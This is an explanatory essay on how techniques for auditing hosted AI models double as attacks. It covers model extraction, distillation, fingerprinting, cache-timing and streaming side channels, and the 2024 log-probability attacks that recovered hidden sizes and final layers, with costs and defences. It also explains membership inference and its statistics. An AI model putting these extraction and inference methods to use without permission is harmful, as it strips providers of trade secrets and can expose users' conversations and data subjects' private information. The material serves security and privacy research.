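# When AI auditing techniques also serve as attacks on deployed AI services

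## What a deployed AI service reveals and who wants to know it

Most people who use a commercial AI model never have a copy of it. The model runs on the computers of a provider, the company that offers access, and a customer's program sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The provider usually keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), code and training data private, so outsiders who want to check the model have to work from its answers. Researchers have spent about ten years developing ways to do this, and security specialists know most of the same methods as attacks. A method that lets a customer check whether a provider has swapped one model for another, or lets an author check whether a model was trained on her novel, can also help a rival copy the model or expose private information about a person.

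### The path of one request

When a program sends a question to a hosted language model, it submits the conversation so far, the name of the model, and optional settings such as how random the answer should be, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and appends it. These two steps repeat on the longer text until the answer is complete.

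Along with the text of the answer, the customer receives the model's name and the number of tokens in the question and in the answer. The response also includes how many of the question's tokens came from a cache (a store of recently processed text) and how many tokens the model spent on reasoning. Some models will also return log probabilities on request. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a possible next token, so a token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69, and a near-certain token has one close to zero. OpenAI's interface offers these scores for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but not for every model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. The customer cannot read the reasoning itself, but OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the company's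 newer interface, describes an option to receive reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which a program can carry into the next turn of a conversation.

The answer also reveals information on its way back to the user. Many services stream it, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user does not have to wait for the whole text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) point out in *Whisper Leak* that TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of each chunk but reveals its length to within a small constant. An internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore record the sizes of the chunks and the pauses between them without being able to read the text. OpenAI partly addresses this by adding random characters to streamed messages by default to even out their sizes, according to its developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

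A fast response can also hint that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening text, because a provider can cache its work on that text and reuse it to respond sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues tested for this statistically in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) and found caches shared across users at seven API providers, including OpenAI.

What an outsider can observe depends on their access. A paying customer sees the text, token counts and delays in her own session. Another customer of the same provider may be able to detect the effects of a shared cache. An eavesdropper on the network sees only the size and timing of the traffic, but can see these for other people's conversations.

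### Six techniques and their two uses

*Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour from its outputs. An honest investigator may use it to learn what rule a closed model follows, for example whether a credit-scoring model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode. The same technique can give an attacker a working copy of the model without paying to train one.

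*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and it can be used for extraction. Companies routinely distill their own models. OpenAI, for example, describes its GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as distilled and sells distillation to customers as a product. The legitimate purpose is to find out whether a smaller, cheaper model can do the same job. Distillation without the provider's permission gives a competitor abilities that the provider paid to develop, which is what providers objected to when they reported copying campaigns in 2026.

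*Fingerprinting* identifies a model, or its ancestry, from characteristic features of its outputs. People who buy access through a reseller want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for, and *KBF* (2026) audits such resellers with harmless factual questions. But an attacker who learns which model an application uses can go straight to that model's known weaknesses.

*Membership inference* is the attempt to judge whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A researcher can use it to check whether a model was trained on the questions of an exam it later passed, and a stranger can use it to learn about a patient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

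*Training-data extraction* gets a model to reproduce text that it memorised. *Leak It* (2026) proposes it as the proper measure for privacy audits, since it shows how much of a given document a model will repeat. If the document contains someone's address, the audit can retrieve that address. For this reason, *Leak It* reports only masked totals and yes-or-no results from its experiment on personal information.

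A *side channel* leaks information through timing, message size or a similar trace rather than through the intended output. The cache study by Gu and colleagues used timing differences to audit whether a provider shares a cache between customers, but the same differences can reveal what another customer recently typed.

### Why audits and attacks look alike

Auditors and attackers look for the same kind of fact: something the provider has not disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores model developers annually on what they make public, found that companies were least open about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release. If a developer published a searchable list of its training documents, an author would have much less need for membership inference, though still some, because the list could be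 wrong.

They also usually have the same access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds. With black-box access an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, white-box access opens the whole system including its weights, and outside-the-box access covers context such as documentation, training data and internal test results. To public knowledge, they wrote, voluntary external audits of the leading closed systems had so far relied mainly on black-box access. (They class token probabilities as grey-box. The literature on extraction is looser and tends to call anything a public API returns black-box.)

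*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the specific system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues stress its limits. For instance, an auditor cannot study a content filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying fault. These positions are compatible, since the first sets a minimum and the second warns against stopping there. But an auditor with only black-box access has to infer whatever she is not allowed to inspect from the system's outputs, as an attacker does.

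The overlap between auditing and attack is explicit in privacy research. NIST describes privacy auditing as measuring a system's actual protection by mounting privacy attacks on it, including membership inference. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, catalogue eleven types of attack and recommend the catalogue to developers who want to test their own systems. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) calls the technique it improves inherently dual-use and asks readers to apply it only in authorised audits, controlled research and privacy-risk evaluation, though nothing in the technique itself can enforce this.

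Audits and attacks differ mostly in permission and in what happens to the results, rather than in the measurement itself. In some cases they also differ in the number of queries. Copying a large model's behaviour takes a great many, compared with the few needed to check which model a reseller serves.

### From small classifiers to language models

The idea of extracting a model through a commercial prediction API goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Lowd and Meek had already shown in 2005 how to recover simple linear classifiers, with spam filters in mind. But by 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML were selling services that let customers upload data, have a model trained on it, and query the result. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction.

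These services returned a confidence value along with each answer, and the confidence values gave the models away. Take logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability. The squeezing follows a known formula,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where x stands for the inputs, w for the secret weights and β for the secret constant. Anyone can run the formula backwards, and each answer then becomes one linear equation in the unknowns. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 answers are enough.

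Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Copying a decision tree on BigML, which needed a different method, took 1,150 queries. In both cases the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They then tried the obvious defence of returning answers without confidence values. Extraction needed up to 100 times more queries but was still possible. For small neural networks that returned only answers, they needed an average of 108,200 queries per model to reach roughly 99% agreement, and they were unsure whether a larger effort would save an attacker any money compared with paying for predictions.

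Researchers soon moved from such classifiers to language systems. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted models, cites work from 2020 on extracting APIs built on BERT, an early language model, and on attacking machine translation systems. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes other research showing that extraction can succeed using only made-up queries instead of real data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources.

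Attackers' goals have shifted away from exact copies. An attacker can hope to recover the exact parameters of a logistic regression. For models in general, NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. Because this hardness concerns the worst case, an attacker may still succeed in easy cases like Amazon's in 2016, recover single facts about a model, or build a copy that is good enough to sell.

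### Whose secret is at stake

When a hosted model leaks information, at least three parties can lose something. The provider can lose trade secrets, such as the model's size and weights. Users can lose the privacy of what they type and read. Data subjects, the people whose information was in the training data, can also lose privacy, even if they have never used the service or heard of the company. Model extraction mainly hurts providers, traffic analysis mainly hurts users, and membership inference and training-data extraction mainly hurt data subjects. Fingerprinting is harder to classify because it sometimes hurts only a reseller, by exposing that it secretly substituted a cheaper model.

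A defence that protects one party may not protect another. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. NIST notes that it guards against membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, because its purpose is to protect the training data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a learning procedure that discards its training data and sets every weight to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because the data had no influence on the model, but an outsider can still easily recover all the weights.

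However, harm to one party can lead to harm to another. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) argue against treating these attacks in isolation, since a successful extraction can help an attacker recover training data. One type of model in the 2016 study is built partly from its own training examples, so a copy of the model automatically contained information about them.

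A provider has a commercial reason to protect its own model. Its reasons to protect a data subject with whom it has no contract are weaker and come largely from law and reputation. Other things being equal, providers will therefore probably fix leaks of trade secrets faster than leaks of personal data. When a provider justifies a restriction on security grounds, it is worth asking whom the restriction protects.

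### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions make it easier to compare cases as different as a copied classifier and an overheard conversation: what the auditor learns, what the attacker gains, who can fix the leak and what they would give up to do so, and what the researchers withheld.

In the 2016 study, an auditor would have learned details that Amazon's documentation left out, including which variant of logistic regression the service used and how it handled missing inputs. An attacker could have gained free predictions from a model that someone else charged for, and possibly a way to evade detection if the model was built to catch spam or malware.

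Only the services could fix the leak. They could stop returning confidence values, but that would hurt honest customers who relied on them. They could instead round the values. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the extraction of logistic regressions, but rounding to two or three weakened it.

Tramèr and colleagues withheld rather little. They notified the affected services in February 2016, an early example in this field of what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, and released the source code of their attacks with the paper.

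## Log probabilities and the hidden size of commercial models

The equations used to extract Amazon's classifiers in 2016 do not work on a large language model, which has billions of weights and many nonlinear layers. For years most specialists, including some who had built extraction attacks, thought exact extraction from a commercial language model was impractical. In March 2024 two teams showed that a customer could still exploit the last layer, which is linear, to learn details that OpenAI had never published.

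Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presented using log probabilities to find a model's hidden size as an attack and worked with the providers to block it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found nearly the same thing but suggested that providers not block it, because customers could use it to check what they were buying.

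### Why the answers reveal the model's width

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of this vector is the model's hidden size, or width, and in large models it is usually several thousand. To choose the next token, the model has to turn the vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and there are far more of them than there are numbers in the vector, since OpenAI's models at the time had vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens. The model does the conversion by multiplying the vector by a fixed table of weights:

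ℓ = W h

Here h is the internal vector of d numbers, W is the final layer, with v rows and d columns, and ℓ is the list of v logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

W stays the same from one question to the next, which limits the answers the model can give. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden size of two. Two numbers then determine all three scores, so every answer lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw only the answers could notice the plane and conclude that the hidden size is two. A real model's answers likewise occupy a d-dimensional slice of a v-dimensional space, and the number of independent directions among them is the hidden size. Finlayson and colleagues call this slice the model's image.

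Customers see log probabilities rather than logits, but this hides very little. Softmax discards only a constant shared by all the logits (adding five to every logit leaves every probability unchanged), and Finlayson and colleagues prove that the probabilities, like the logits, are confined to d dimensions. Machine-learning researchers had been writing about this restriction, the "softmax bottleneck", since at least 2018, but using it to learn about somebody else's model was new in 2024.

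OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned log probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. They also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a particular word. An outsider could use both features together to reconstruct the full list. Carlini's team found that logit bias alone was enough, though at a higher cost.

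### What the two teams recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested their method on six open models whose hidden sizes are public. For five of them, the measured size was exactly right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of the nominal 768, and found that the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

They then measured five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Costs are in US dollars.

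| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For Ada and Babbage the team recovered the entire final layer and compared it with the real weights. The typical error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. For scale, a randomly initialised layer was off by about 0.02 in the team's tests on open models. For the other three models they only estimated the cost, because they did not want to put the weights at risk. (One sentence in the paper has the layer extraction working on all five models, which conflicts with the notes to its own table.)

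Finlayson's team had no such confirmation from OpenAI. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a different version of GPT-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. Corrupted outputs can only raise the count, so the true hidden size was probably lower. The team settled on 4,096, the nearest lower power of two, because designers tend to choose powers of two.

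The point about corrupted outputs is sound, but the argument from powers of two is weak, because OpenAI has built models with other hidden sizes, such as Babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600). It is safer to conclude that the hidden size was at most about 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues went on to infer that the model used roughly 7 billion parameters at a time, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many. They allowed that the total could be much larger if OpenAI used a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model processes each token. The parameter estimate deserves less confidence than the hidden size, because it depends on that figure and also assumes that OpenAI chose ordinary proportions.

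### How far one layer is from a copy

The final layer contains a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Someone with only this layer could convert internal vectors into scores, but would lack the network that produces the vectors and provides nearly all of the model's ability.

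Even the recovered layer is slightly scrambled. Mixing the coordinates of the internal vector and adjusting W to compensate would leave the answers unchanged, so no number of questions can determine which version the provider uses. Carlini and colleagues prove that exact recovery from the outputs is impossible for standard transformers, the type of network behind these models. They corrected for the mixing before measuring the errors quoted above.

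The method also works only on the last layer, because it depends on a property of linear maps and the earlier steps are not linear. The team saw no obvious way to extend it and wrote that learning the layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. They left open whether this kind of extraction would ever threaten providers more than distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

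An attacker mainly learns the model's width, which tends to go with its total number of parameters and so gives a rough idea of how much the model costs to run. The width also lets a competitor compare the sizes of different models from the same provider. Carlini's team suggested that a recovered layer might help with other attacks, but did not test this. They considered the result important mainly because it showed that precise information about the internals of a deployed transformer can be extracted, which nobody had done before.

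### A signature that customers could check

Finlayson's team were more interested in the image than in the width, because two separately trained models are very unlikely to have the same image, so it can serve as a signature. They tested this on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. An output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's image and no other, not even those of the snapshots just before and after it.

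A customer could use such a signature to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the model's scores change but its image does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt (instructions placed before the customer's own text) or retrained only part of the model. If the image also changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues thought it might also be possible to recognise LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes a limited change to the weights, but left the method for future work. They had tested the signature only on open models, not on unannounced updates by a commercial provider.

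The signature can also show where a model came from. Some developers release open models under licences that forbid commercial use, and a company could sell access to one of them behind a hidden prompt that gives it a new name. The prompt would not affect W, so the image would still match. But Finlayson's team acknowledge that light fine-tuning would be enough to escape detection. A match is therefore strong evidence that two services run the same model or share its final layer, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because the sensitivity that helps the signature detect updates also makes it change when a copied model is fine-tuned.

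OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Carlini and colleagues explain that providers keep such details secret because the models are expensive to train and because attacks become easier when the attacker knows more about the target. Finlayson's team replied that knowing the hidden size does not help a competitor improve its own model, and concluded that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harms to providers.

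They are probably right about the hidden size, but other information is also at stake. Anyone who can measure the hidden size this way can also get the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which are useful for training an imitation or working out a hidden prompt. Finlayson's team answered that both threats already existed and that their methods only made them more efficient. A provider could reasonably object that the expense of copying a model is much of what protects it.

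### Permission, deletion and the withheld numbers

Carlini's team had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They give the timeline in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They built a working demonstration in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack affected them. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024. The team then published the attack.

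Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so much of this was research by one AI company's staff on another's products. One author worked at OpenAI. The team got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, checked the results with the company, and then deleted all the data. They chose the five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models they had advance permission to test, although Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

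In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", Carlini's team published the hidden sizes of Ada, Babbage and Babbage-002, reasoning that the numbers could do no harm because OpenAI had already deprecated those models. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. Those confirmed figures stayed private, but Finlayson's team published an estimate for another version of GPT-3.5-turbo that same month.

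Carlini and colleagues cited this near-simultaneous discovery as a reason to publish. They argued that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it, and that if another group had found it, malicious actors probably could too. There is less reason to keep the two numbers private today, because OpenAI's API reference lists shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and October 23 for the version Finlayson's team measured. By the reasoning Carlini's team applied to Ada and Babbage, the GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 figure should now be harmless too.

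### What the fixes cost honest users

OpenAI and Google limited requests that used log probabilities and logit bias together. Carlini's team had found that their attack cost about ten times as much with only one of these features, so the restriction made extraction more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and the team notes in its blog post that this alone had kept Anthropic safe from the attack.

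Finlayson and colleagues doubted that high prices would protect a model for long. Most of the expense comes from finding the model's image, and one person could find it and share it with everyone else.

Both teams expected that a provider could stop the attack by removing logit bias, but developers use the setting to block unwanted words, keep answers in a required format, and imitate some effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. Adding random noise to the scores would also stop the attack, but could make the model less useful. Limits on how often customers can use logit bias would have to apply across all accounts, since an attacker can open several. Enforcing them would require a central record of everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks.

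Other defences change the model instead of the API. A developer could build a model whose final step has no bottleneck. This would stop both teams' methods completely, but the developer would have to train a new model, and customers would lose the signature. Carlini's team also showed how to disguise a model's width by adding fake dimensions to the final layer after training. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This disguise would fool auditors as well as attackers.

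Logit bias can leak information even when an API returns no probabilities. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can expose even the constant shared by all logits, which softmax discards. Chen and Gong propose reordering the arithmetic to suppress this leak while keeping logit bias available.

### Numerical precision from a single answer

Log probabilities can also reveal how precisely a provider's computers do their arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and a provider can save memory and time by using fewer. Common formats include FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and BF16, which uses 16 and is much coarser. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, 2026) that an outsider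 can use 20 log probabilities from a single request to tell which format a model's logits were in.

A coarse number format can represent only certain values, like a ruler marked only in centimetres. Converting logits to log probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the gaps between them are unchanged in the numbers the customer receives.

The team found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, as did Google's Gemini 2.0, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Logits are the scores at the end of the computation, and a provider may use other formats elsewhere in the model. A competitor gains little from knowing the format. A customer might care more, because a provider that quietly moves to lower-precision arithmetic could change the quality of the answers. Checking the logit format would be a very cheap way to notice such a move, whereas recovering the size of GPT-3.5-turbo-1106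 had cost $800.

### What the main APIs return now

GPT-6 Astra lacks log probabilities because of a rule that also affects other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log probabilities option from their requests unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the company also rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without reasoning, so under the same rule they would return no log probabilities either.

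OpenAI restricted access to log probabilities gradually. In a thread on its developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one contributor points out that no reasoning model had offered them, starting with the first, o1-preview. The models after GPT-5 were less consistent. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported tests in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log probability of the token the model chose if reasoning was off. Requests for several alternative tokens often ended in a server error, and the users could not tell whether this was a policy or a bug.

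Google promoted log probabilities and then withdrew them from its newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, promising that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Access was intermittent even then, and the developer who started the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* described almost a year in which the feature came and went. In spring 2026, contributors to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that it had stopped working from one day to the next. That August, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or deliberate. The reply, which gave no reason, was that the API was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer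 return log probabilities. According to J_Kvt, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

The 2024 papers do not account for all of these restrictions. The March 2024 changes were a direct response to Carlini's team, but OpenAI's later restriction depends on whether a model is a reasoning model, and OpenAI does not explain it in its GPT-6 guide. Security may be part of the reason, since log probabilities also help people who want to distill a model. Another possibility is that log probabilities are less useful for reasoning models. The answer is often already determined by the time such a model starts to write it, so a high probability on the final words may be weak evidence that the answer is right.

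Some developers had nonetheless come to depend on them. The developer who opened the GPT-5 thread asked whether log probabilities would return and, if not, how else to score the model's confidence in its answers. An application that sorts documents, for example, can use such a score to decide which ones a person should check.

A provider that removes log probabilities to protect its architecture also takes a cheap test away from auditors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, also presented at ICLR 2026, describes a way to watch for unannounced changes to a model by requesting a single token at a time and comparing average log probabilities. This does much of what Finlayson's team wanted from the model's image, without reconstructing the full list of scores, and it reveals nothing about the model's width. OpenAI's customers should still be able to run the test on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning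 switched off, but for GPT-6 Astra they have to use methods that need only the text of the answers.

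## Testing what a model was trained on

Log probabilities can also help show what a model was trained on. They measure how well the model predicts a given document, and a model usually predicts a document better if that document was in its training data. Authors and researchers can use tests based on this idea to look for books or exam questions in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes model owners using such tests to attack their own models before release, as part of assessing the risks to people's data.

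The same tests can expose private information about people. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) established the technique in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tried it on models trained on several datasets, including hospital discharge records. The attacker must already have the record, and a successful test shows only that it was in the training dataset, but in a case like NIST's medical study that is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

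### How a model gives its examples away

Training adjusts a model's weights, over and over, to make the training text more probable. The usual measure of success is the loss. For a document x made of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A model's loss on a document is the average log probability it assigns to each token given the ones before it, with the sign reversed, so a low loss means the model predicted the document well.

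The simplest test flags every document whose loss falls below a threshold as training data. It works badly because loss depends mostly on how predictable the document is. Any model can predict a standard licence agreement, even one it never trained on, while a modernist poem may be hard to predict even after training on it. Instead of using a threshold, Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish inputs the target had trained on from those it had not, based on the target's predictions. They needed only black-box access, and their targets included classifiers trained on Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

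Later tests ask a sharper question: is this loss lower than the same model would have given if the document had been missing from its training data? Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so the tester approximates it with reference models, which resemble the target and whose training data the tester controls. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, is among the strongest tests of this kind. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, records the loss each gives it, and compares two likelihoods:

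Λ(x) = p(observed loss | trained with x) / p(observed loss | trained without x)

Suppose reference models trained on a letter give it losses around 2.0, and those not trained on it give losses around 2.3. A loss of 2.02 from the target model then suggests that it was trained on the letter, while a loss of 2.29 suggests that it was not. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the losses vary within each group.

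LiRA needs tens or hundreds of reference models, which makes it infeasible for testing a large commercial model. Most tests on language models therefore take shortcuts. Some subtract one other model's loss on the document from the tested model's loss. Others divide the tested model's loss by the document's size after compression with an ordinary program such as zlib, on the theory that text which compresses well is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.

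### Why false positives matter most

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use to accuse a company or identify a patient. Those uses depend on how many members the test catches while almost never flagging a non-member.

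"Almost never" has to be very strict when members are rare. Take 100,000 candidate documents, of which 1% were in the training data. A test that catches 5% of members, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, correctly flags 50 of the 1,000 members. It also flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members. Only 50 of its 149 positives are right, or about a third. In general,

precision = (π · TPR) / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

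where π is the share of candidates that are members, TPR is the true-positive rate (the share of members caught) and FPR is the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable, fewer than one positive in 20 would be right. If half the candidates were members, on the other hand, the original test would be right 98% of the time.

If someone starts with a 1% suspicion that a record was in the training data, one positive result from the first test raises it to 34%. An author who sued on that result alone would more likely be wrong than right, but revealing the same result about a patient to a stranger could still be a serious breach of privacy.

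### Results on language models

Some early tests on language models reported AUCs of about 0.8, but the task was often easier than it appeared. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members, so a test could succeed by detecting which passages were about recent events. Das and colleagues later showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several benchmarks of this type.

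Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by taking members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same public collection, the Pile. They ran five attacks on the open Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. The best AUCs were around 0.7 on computer code, and no attack reached 0.6 on any other type of text.

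Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, developers train large models on enormous collections and usually show them each document about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Second, members and non-members overlap, because people quote and repeat each other. On average, about 32% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data, and for code the figure was 77%. Duan and colleagues also altered a few words in documents that the models had trained on, and the attacks then confidently classified them as non-members. This is a flaw in a privacy audit, because a lightly edited medical record exposes as much as the original.

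These attacks used little computing power, so a stronger one might still have worked. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and running LiRA with 128 of them for each target. LiRA clearly beat guessing. But when the targets were trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model scored only 0.553. Repetition helped the attacker a good deal. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when training made two passes over half as much text.

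Results on more recent models are broadly similar. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by two attacks, one of which was the simple zlib comparison. Scores rose as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between the best average AUC and random guessing.

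The cleanest experiment so far is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues. They reran a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, keeping the data and its order the same except for documents they inserted. They chose these documents at random, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model had seen the same text apart from these substitutions, so it served as a near-perfect reference.

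Documents became more probable after the model had seen them once, and in 85% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99% of positives would be wrong. Even if half were members, about a fifth of positives would be wrong. These figures overstate what a real attacker could do, because no real attacker would have such a good reference model.

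Detection rates varied widely between kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition again made the most difference. The share of papers caught rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these numbers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. So a text that websites have copied many times is much easier to detect than a private letter that a developer collected once. This gives the letter's writer some privacy, but also makes it hard for the writer to prove that the developer used the letter.

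Banaei and colleagues could detect training on collections of documents far more reliably than training on single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted set. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore better able to detect training on its work than a writer with a single essay, if it can find suitable documents for comparison.

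### The case against membership tests as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that finding those comparison documents is usually impossible for commercial models, and that no future improvement in the attacks will help.

To accuse a developer of training on a document, the owner needs statistical evidence that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not used it. This requires knowing the test's false-positive rate, and estimating that properly means training many versions of the model without the document. Outsiders cannot do that for a commercial model because they do not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the computing.

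Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other documents that were certainly not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe problems with these attempts. Articles published after the model's cut-off date differ from earlier ones in topic and style, so the model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to membership. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but using them doesn't give the rate for older work, and the stated cut-off date may be wrong.

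A cleverer proposal compares a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and could as easily have picked Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of her books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopaedia pages and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. Unpublished drafts cannot correct for this error, because publishing a text affects what other people write.

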